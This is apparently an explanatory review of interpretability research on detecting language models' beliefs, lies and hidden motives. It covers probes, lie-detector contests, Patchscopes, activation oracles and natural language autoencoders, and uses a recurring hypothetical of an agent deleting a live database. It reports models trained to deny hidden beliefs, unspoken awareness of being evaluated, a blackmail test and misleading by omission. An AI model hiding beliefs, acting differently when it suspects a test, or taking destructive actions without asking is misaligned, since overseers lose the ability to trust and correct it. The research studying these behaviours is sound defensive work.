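The probes were less accurate when the task required several steps of inference. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the types differed only in how often they played A. Accuracy fell below 65% when the types also behaved differently in red and blue rounds. A nonlinear probe showed a similar decline, so the drop did not happen merely because the information was encoded in a form that a linear probe can't read.

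The readings also responded less well to new evidence as a game went on. In one prompt, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, seeing the opponent play A should multiply the odds on the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between changes in the probe's odds and the changes Bayes' rule requires. It fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn of the other two games. Later changes also tended to be too small.

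In Llama, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, and the middle moves were the hardest. If the same holds in agents, a configuration file opened halfway through a long run could have less influence than an early impression from a database's name. The matrix games lasted at most about 30 rounds, so this needs testing on real agent logs.

### Information the models did not use well

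Recovering a fact from activations doesn't show that the model acts on it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) acknowledges this about its probes for a model that chooses among flights, then changes the decoded beliefs directly. Sobotka and colleagues did the same by steering, which adds a probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards a particular belief. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes when that belief is true.

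In the matrix games, steering moved the choices in the intended direction in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, it did so in about 50% of trials, and steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also worked no better than chance. The beliefs therefore had some effect, but it was usually weak. Sobotka and colleagues recognise that the probe may have found only part of a larger representation behind the model's choices.

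In their other test, they did no steering. For each matrix game, they calculated which action would earn the most points if the belief the probe decoded were correct, and compared its payoff with the payoff from the model's own play. Acting on the decoded belief would have increased the payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy.

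The 95% figure comes only from the repeated matrix games and includes gains of any size. The models also had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning. They favored particular letters, and Llama often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A but much less when it was labeled B.

Newer models did better on similar tests, but Sobotka and colleagues had no access to these models' activations, so they used the beliefs the models stated. Acting on those beliefs would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly lost the letter bias.

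### Why accurate readings say little about false beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can recover. This definition is poorly suited to finding false beliefs, because training selects for whatever in the activations best matches the truth.

Suppose the opponent plays A 80% of the time, but the model has wrongly concluded that it prefers B. The model's activations still contain the record of past moves, so a probe can recover a figure close to 80%. Under this definition, the model has an accurate internal belief that it fails to act on. But the model may equally have a false belief that it does act on, stored in a direction that the probe did not learn to use because that direction predicted the truth poorly.

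An inaccurate reading is also ambiguous. The model may have a false belief, have no view, or store an accurate belief in a form that the probe can't read. To identify a false belief, the investigator has to show that the probe's reading and the model's choices are both wrong in the specific way the misleading evidence predicts.

The definition also explains why two findings appear to conflict. Sobotka and colleagues compared models' statements with the truth, and warn that the statements may greatly understate what the models represent. Smolin and Wilder compared statements with the models' other behaviour, and found that one stated probability predicted the best models' decisions nearly as well as their full set of responses did. Suppose the opponent plays A 80% of the time, a probe's estimate is 78%, and the model's stated estimate is 55%, which it bets on. The stated estimate is wrong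 about the opponent's strategy but predicts the model's bets very well.

A result from Sobotka and colleagues supports this explanation. The models' stated beliefs were easier to recover from their activations than the true facts were, even though nobody had yet asked the models what they believed. Sobotka and colleagues take this as evidence that models answer such a question using processing similar to what they use to choose an action.

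Part of the difference may come from the models. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but Smolin and Wilder's strongest result is for more capable models. In Sobotka and colleagues' tests, the reasoning models also stated far more accurate beliefs in almost every setting. Smolin and Wilder's standard is better for finding false beliefs, because a false statement that matches the agent's choices is useful evidence of what the agent believed.

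### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's beliefs without being told which statements are true. It therefore seemed capable of finding beliefs that are false. The method takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give each pair consistent and confident answers. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are its outputs for the two statements, training minimises the average of

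(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from outputting 50% for everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80%, and slightly better on average than the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62% on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the general design that today's chatbots use.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B. Their probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and 50% was the lowest possible score under their scoring method. The probes had evidently found a property other than truth that reversed when a sentence was negated. Many properties do this. For example, one sentence in a pair could be something people often say, or typical of databases with such names, while the other is not.

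The probe's outputs are not degrees of belief either, because training pushes them towards certainty even if the model is unsure. The penalty is 0.16 for a probe that gives 60% and 40% to a pair, and 0.0001 for one that gives 99% and 1%.

Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar objection to probes trained on labelled true and false sentences. People can label only sentences whose truth they know, and the true ones are usually also what most people believe or what textbooks contain. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, later re-examined such probes on two open models with more realistic data. They confirmed some of the earlier findings, but the probes still had difficulty with statements the models had generated themselves.

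### Sincere errors that resemble knowledge

Even a probe that works well on ordinary facts may miss a false statement that the model represents as true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two small open models more than 12,000 factual questions and divided the wrong answers into two groups. Some came from a strong association. For example, a model trained on text that often mentions Barack Obama near Chicago may answer that he was born there. Others were closer to guesses, such as naming a city as the birthplace of someone the model has no information about.

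To separate the two groups, the researchers blocked information from the name in the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as one from association. By this measure, Llama 3 8B made 1,406 errors from association and 7,381 other errors.

Existing detectors separated guess-like errors from correct answers well, with AUROC between about 0.86 and 0.93 on Llama, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors from association. The model had produced the association errors in much the same way as it recalls real facts, with similar activations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

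Training the models to decline questions they would get wrong had the same problem. The trained models declined 82% of the questions that had led to guess-like errors but only 33% of those that had led to errors from association.

The mistake about orders-tmp could be of the second kind. The model has probably seen "tmp" attached to disposable files and databases often, so calling orders-tmp disposable may look internally like ordinary recall. A detector that looks for signs of guessing would then miss the mistake. This extrapolates from the work of Cheang and colleagues, who studied facts from training rather than an agent's conclusions about its surroundings. An investigator can test it by comparing the detector's output for misleadingly named databases with its output for accurately named ones.

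### Why lie detectors stay quiet

A lie detector should not flag a sincere error, because the agent is not lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By that definition, a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green.

The data used to train detectors usually reflects this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it then gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Statements the model always gets wrong therefore contribute no lies, and nothing in these examples trains a detector to recognize a sincere error. An agent that deletes orders-tmp with the words "Cleaning up" also hasn't made a claim for the detector to judge.

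Current detectors also struggle with beliefs that a model does hold. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. One model's belief was that the user is a woman. The model mentioned this in its reasoning and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but told the user it had no information about their gender.

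The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. When they instructed the untrained versions of these models to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, the two activation probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

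The research group EleutherAI reached a similar view of probes after a month-long lie-detection contest in July 2026. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The teams could enter detectors that read only text, or ones that also used the suspect model's internals. EleutherAI's account gives these AUROC scores on the contest's two validation sets, Iris and Notus, with the ranges covering the three families:

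| Detector | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' language-model judge, text only | 0.95–0.97 | 0.53–0.61 | 0.76 |
| Organisers' probe on average activations | 0.48–0.95 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.64 |
| Organisers' probe on a follow-up question | 0.48–0.99 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.63 |
| Organisers' version of Cooney and colleagues' probe | 0.34–0.85 | 0.50–0.71 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.96–0.98 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.93 |
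| EleutherAI, with model internals | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.95 |

A probing method that was almost perfect on one model family could be useless on another. EleutherAI later ran five of its own linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset, but each also gave lies lower scores than honest replies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The team's final entry used a single probe, and only when the transcript included tool use and no claim that the judge could check. Another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with scores of roughly 0.95 for text alone and 0.97 with internals. The organisers had yet to announce the final ranking, which depends on hidden test data.

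EleutherAI's text-only detector worked largely by checking facts. A small model answered the question itself, listed the suspect model's claims, and judged the reply deceptive if any confident claim was false. Such a judge can catch sincere errors as well as lies, provided the suspect states them and the judge has the right answer. Judges could also use their own knowledge to guess which questions the suspect could answer. When EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, "I don't know", three judges separated the questions the suspect could answer from the others with AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76.

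A judge can't tell from general knowledge whether the orders-tmp database is live, because that depends on one company's server. It would need access to the configuration file and would have to know that the database's status was worth checking. EleutherAI also warns that agents may mislead by leaving things out, without making any false claim, and that existing definitions and benchmarks handle such cases badly.

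## Reading beliefs nobody thought to ask about

Suppose the agent deleted orders-tmp because it believed the server had made a backup that morning. A probe for whether a database is live would not reveal that belief, because an investigator has to suspect a belief before training a probe to find it. Several newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary words, so they can reveal a belief that nobody suspected. However, these descriptions can be false even when they are fluent.

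### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to describe its activations, with no extra training. An investigator runs the agent's log through the model and copies the activation at one token and one layer. They then run the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replace the activation at X with the copied one. The text the model then writes is the reading.

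Researchers can score these readings on facts with known answers, such as the capital of a country. On twelve tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, the method did significantly better than trained probes on six and about as well on five.

The reading depends heavily on the layer. As one model processed the last word of "Alexander the Great", the readings changed across layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. Someone who looked only at an early layer would have got the wrong subject.

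The second prompt includes nothing from the agent's log, so the log can influence the reading only through the copied activation. But the model keeps computing after it receives the activation, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that this can add information. If the reading for orders-tmp is "a temporary database used for testing", the activation may encode only the name, and the model may have inferred the rest while writing.

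### Belief Dominance

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use Patchscopes to measure which of two competing answers is stronger inside a model. Their wider aim is to test a proposed indicator of consciousness, but the measure doesn't depend on any view about consciousness.

In a typical prompt, the model reads that the Infiniti QX was manufactured by Fiat and has to say who manufactured it. The model has previously answered "Nissan" when nothing contradicted it. It now reasons in writing and gives a final answer. For each token of the reasoning and each of a range of layers, the researchers move the activation into the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They do this at several layers of the second run and check whether "Nissan" or "Fiat" appears in any of the resulting texts. The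 Belief Dominance of an answer *b* is

BD(*b*) = (1/*NL*) Σ *ψ*(*i*, *ℓ*, *b*),

where the sum covers *N* tokens and *L* layers, and *ψ* is 1 if the answer appears for token *i* and layer *ℓ*, and 0 otherwise. If "Nissan" appears for 120 of 200 combinations and "Fiat" for 50, their scores are 0.60 and 0.25, a difference of 0.35 in favour of Nissan. In practice, the researchers leave out tokens at which neither answer ever appears.

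The prompts varied in how they presented the false answer and in who the model should trust. The table gives the median difference for two models on 300 factual questions. Positive numbers favour the true answer.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
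| The same, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Stated as fact, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Stated as fact, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A second task, about which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to, showed smaller effects in the expected directions.

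To test whether these states influence the answer, the researchers took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it while the model was reasoning. The model's relative preference shifted toward that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift of any size counted, so the final answer may have changed less often.

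The last two rows of the table suggest that Belief Dominance partly measures something other than belief. An instruction to defer to the user is not evidence about who makes a car, yet in Gemma it moved the score by almost half a point. The measure may be picking up the answer the model is preparing to give. It also covers reasoning in which the model may write out both candidates, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the written text to future work. That comparison is essential for a silent belief, because an investigator would want "test copy" to appear in the readings at tokens where the agent has written nothing like it.

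### Activation oracles

Belief Dominance requires the investigator to name the candidates in advance. An activation oracle accepts broader questions, such as "What is the model assuming about this database?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input, along with a question in plain words, and to write an answer. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. If **h** is the oracle's own activation at that placeholder and **v** is the one under study, the oracle continues from

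**h′** = **h** + |**h**| **v**/|**v**|.

This rescales **v** to the same length as **h** before adding it, so activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it was true. In a third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it was given.

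Another test used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. The word was not in the text, and the oracle had never been trained on activations from such models.

A question put to an oracle can suggest an answer, as can a question put directly to the agent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the questions changed the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. When asked why a model had replied as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Both problems were probably worse because these oracles were trained on a narrow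 set of questions.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build one from two modified copies of the model under study.

- The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
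- The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

If the description leaves out too much, the reconstructor can't get close to the original. Training therefore minimises the average of

|**h** − **ĥ**|²,

where **h** is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets more reward for those that lead to a smaller error. Nobody has to label what the activation means.

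This formula doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a piece of text and writes down what a model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of it. During later training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from the style of those summaries.

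The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's average error to the average error from always guessing the mean activation. If the NLA's error is 0.2 and guessing the mean gives 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The Claude NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end of training.

The researchers also checked whether the verbaliser's descriptions contained information in a private code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

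The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. Before Opus began the second line, the NLA described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

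### The user who was not Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. The NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model thought the user's native language was not English but, for example, Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. They say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation.

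The model may have silently and falsely believed that the user was Russian, or the same training data may have taught it to prepare a Russian reply without concluding anything about who was writing. In five transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This pattern rules out random mentions, but a plan to reply in Russian would also produce it. An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by asking the model to recommend a newspaper or explain an English idiom and seeing whether it still treats the user as Russian.

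An NLA can also miss things. Each of the Claude NLAs reads only one layer, and in a test on a model with a hidden motive, the motive appeared in descriptions from an NLA at one layer but not from others at a later layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with NLAs discovered that motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. What an NLA reveals also depends on which token it reads. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when models were hiding a secret word, the word appeared in descriptions at only 14% to 27% of positions.

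Reading every position usually takes too much compute, since each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduce the compute by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked better than describing single tokens for detecting a long passage that the model had made up, but worse for finding a secret word that the activations encoded most strongly at one point. The moment when an agent mistakes orders-tmp for a test copy could easily be brief, so an investigator should read the tokens just before the deletion one at a time.

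An investigator may not need to train a new NLA for each version of an agent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained on one model explained almost as much variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Researchers have used NLAs most extensively to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. That belief is true in a test, but if the agent holds it while working on a company's real server, it is false and could make the agent careless, because no real customer would seem to be at risk.

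To measure it in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript's replies and generated a description for each token. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and one positive judgement was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model's judgement on 97% of them.

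Anthropic reported in May 2026 that this method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test in the destructive-actions transcripts. The method flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten, no transcript contained a written suspicion. Anthropic has continued to use NLAs this way. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs picked up apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

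These percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and such errors were independent, checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least for similar text. The method can also miss test awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, fewer transcripts had an NLA signal than had a written statement by Claude that it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell on the short passage containing that statement.

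Nobody can check the readings directly against what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief. Adding an internal direction associated with being tested raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. They also rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences were within noise.

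Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. Two kinds of prompts could help distinguish these explanations. One is exam questions from real students, which look like a benchmark but come from someone who needs an answer. The other is realistic requests that the model has been told are part of a test. If the NLA measure follows the formatting in both cases, it is probably not measuring belief.

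The same ambiguity affects any search for a false "this is a test" belief in real work. The method flagged two of 50 real Claude Code transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA had apparently described the subject of the conversation rather than a mistaken belief about it. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude wrote that the real internet was simulated, so Anthropic used NLAs for the reverse purpose, to look for doubts that Claude had not written down.

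### Fluent descriptions with false details

NLA descriptions often contain plainly untrue details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and that false claims were usually at least related to the subject. They therefore read descriptions mainly for themes.

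This is a serious limitation when looking for false beliefs, because they are often wrong in only one detail. For example, "the agent is about to delete a test database" and "the agent is about to delete a live database" have the same theme.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one publicly released NLA on distinctions of this size, using the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The NLA's own description matched better than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a copy of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is compatible with guessing. The false claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's beliefs remain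 untested and may be harder.

The result follows from how NLAs are trained. Training rewards a description for allowing the right activation to be reconstructed, but not for ruling out a similar description that is false. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state while being wrong about what that state does.

Rewarding true claims helps to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a language model could confirm from the text and penalised those it could refute. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, but they became vague when the researchers applied this reward throughout a long training run. The reward also can't correct claims about the beliefs of the model being studied, because the text doesn't show whether those claims are true.

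Training an NLA for longer doesn't reliably help either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and about the methods a model used for mental arithmetic and other mathematics.

### Checking a reading

Suppose an NLA describes the activation just before the deletion as "about to remove a disposable test database". The investigator can first generate several more descriptions of the same activation. The verbaliser's wording is partly random, so an accidental detail is unlikely to recur every time. Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins required one kind of signal in Claude's answers to appear at ten or more tokens in at least three of five rounds of descriptions. Recurrence across neighbouring tokens is also a good sign, since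 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims recurred more often than false ones. But repetition won't remove a systematic error, such as a tendency to call anything with "tmp" in its name disposable.

Anthropic also used the template lens, or T-lens, which can help check the NLA's description. It measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. If the activation before the deletion resembles the average for "disposable", this supports the NLA's description. The T-lens doesn't generate text, so it can't produce a false story, but it gives only a score for a single word. Both tools also read the same activations, so they could both be responding to the database's name.

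Matched control passages address that problem. The investigator runs copies of the agent that have read the configuration file and consistently protect orders-tmp in other tasks. The investigator then applies the NLA at the same point in a similar clean-up request. If the NLA still describes a disposable test database, the description comes from the name. This check matters especially because the verbaliser is a modified copy of the model under investigation. Given an activation that encodes only "orders-tmp", it might make the same inference that the investigator suspects the agent made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could in principle infer things that the activation does not encode.

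The description may also just paraphrase nearby text, an objection that *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* calls text inversion. If the agent has written "removing leftovers", a description that mentions disposable data adds little. Anthropic guarded against this by checking that the surrounding text did not already contain the words or doubts in the NLA's description. A stricter test is to give another model the text without the activation and ask it what the agent seems to be assuming.

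The choice of that other model can change the result. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify things like a writer's native language, either from the text or from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 wordings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. An investigator who compares an NLA only with a weak model may credit the NLA with finding something that a careful person could have found by reading the log.

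Even an accurate description may not explain what the agent did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from several models and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that adds a random number to a fixed amount. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and Gemma gave the range of results as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The names had apparently led Gemma to treat "max" as an upper limit.

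The researchers then gave Opus 4.8 the original transcripts and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labelled components, did not improve its predictions for either model studied. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

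## Telling a false belief from a true belief that goes unused

Even a well-checked reading of the agent's activations doesn't explain why it deleted orders-tmp. Suppose the agent thought the database was probably a test copy. It may have deleted the database for that reason. Or it may have had enough doubt that it should have asked the engineer, but deleted the database anyway. It may also have cared little about losing the orders. If so, it needs retraining or tighter permissions rather than a clearer label. An agent that doesn't use what it knows needs a step that makes it do so, such as comparing its options before every deletion.

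### Splitting the expected loss in two

Okcu and colleagues use their estimates of an agent's belief and values to work out how much of its expected loss comes from uncertainty, and how much from choosing badly given that uncertainty. With the invented payoffs for orders-tmp, and a decoded belief of 90% that it is a test copy, the expected values are:

| Choice | If it is a test copy (90%) | If it is live (10%) | Expected value |
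|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Learn the truth at no cost, then choose | 10 | 8 | 9.8 |

Let *v*(*s*, *a*) be the value of action *a* in state *s*, and let E be the average over states, weighted by the agent's belief. If the agent takes action *a*, then

- its expected regret is *Δ* = E[max *v*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*v*(*s*, *a*)], the shortfall compared with learning the truth first. Here it is 9.8 − (−1) = 10.8.
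- its belief-action gap is *R* = max E[*v*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*v*(*s*, *a*)], the shortfall compared with the best action the agent could have chosen on its actual belief. Here it is 8 − (−1) = 9.
- its value of perfect information is *I* = E[max *v*(*s*, *a*′)] − max E[*v*(*s*, *a*′)], the further gain from learning the truth. Here it is 9.8 − 8 = 1.8.

The expected regret is always the sum of the other two, *Δ* = *R* + *I*. Here, the gap makes up most of it. An agent that was 90% sure and had these values should have asked, so its belief alone does not explain the deletion.

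If the agent is instead 99% confident, deleting has an expected value of 8.9 and is the best choice, so the gap is zero and the expected regret is only 1.08. But if the database is live, the agent ends up 108 points worse off than if it had asked. The formulas average over the agent's own belief, so a confident mistake barely affects their results. A gap of zero can mean that the agent decided well or that it acted consistently on a false belief, and telling which requires the ground truth.

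The gap also depends on the agent's values. For the careless agent that counts the loss of a live database as only 10, the gap at 90% falls from 9 to zero. An investigator who assumes the agent shares the engineer's priorities can therefore mistake unusual values for an unused belief.

### 3,194 moves through a grid

Okcu and colleagues applied this calculation to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. In each of 200 runs, the model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. It made 3,194 moves in total. Before each move, it received the whole grid as text and was told whether it held the key, but it did not see its earlier moves.

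The researchers used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position, the key and the door. They did this once at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the model's reasoning. For the earlier point, they also made the model choose a move without reasoning. They inferred its values by assuming that it was more likely to make moves that led to states it valued more:

Pr(*a*) = exp(*g*(*s*ₐ)) / Σ exp(*g*(*s*ₐ′)),

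where *s*ₐ is the state that move *a* leads to, *g* is the value of that state, and the sum covers all four moves. They fitted *g* to the moves the model actually made.

| Average per move | All moves, before reasoning | All moves, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
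| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, the gap fell by more than 40%, while the decoded beliefs became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring a model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, on the 2,465 moves for which every probe was right both before and after reasoning.

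The estimates behind these numbers are weak. On states not used to train them, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Guessing among the 39 open cells would be right 2.6% of the time. Before reasoning, 95.5% of readings were within one cell of the right position, but this fell to 60.8% afterwards. The model had the full grid in its input throughout, so the extra uncertainty after reasoning may well come from the probes rather than the model.

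The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for picking one of the four moves at random. That improvement could account for part of the fall in the gap, because the values are estimated from the same moves used to measure the gap, and a better fit tends to make those moves look more sensible. For the same reason, the method can treat a regular error as a preference. If an agent always deletes databases with temporary-looking names, even ones it knows to be live, values fitted to its behaviour will rate deletion highly and the gap will be small.

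In the three wall collisions, the model correctly reported the wall when Okcu and colleagues asked about it in a separate run. They acknowledge that a question can bring out information the model did not use when it moved, so the model may not have considered the wall when choosing its move.

In a larger test, the researchers stopped the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move, and asked it six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of them. Mistakes about these six facts therefore explain few of the changes. But none of the questions was about the route, so the model could have changed its mind about which way led to the key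 and still given the same answers.

In the same measurements, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also announced its choice in the text, its preference nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. If agents behave similarly in longer tasks, the belief behind a deletion could be easier to find well before the command than in the last few tokens before it.

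### Adding a true sentence to the text

The simplest causal test is to add a correction to the log, such as "The shop writes its orders to orders-tmp", and resample the agent. Some runs should instead get an equally long true sentence about an unrelated database, in case any interruption makes the agent more careful.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored something it had just observed, such as by looking for a knife after seeing one on the table. To estimate what the agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to the log and measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. They then subtracted the difference measured for the question without the log, to remove any general tendency to answer yes.

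The agents typically had no strong belief before they acted. They formed a wrong belief after acting but before seeing the result, and on average it was still wrong once the result was in their context. Adding a description of the true state corrected the belief, and the agents then succeeded markedly more often. This is good evidence that the false belief had caused some of their failures, although the description may also have supplied other useful facts.

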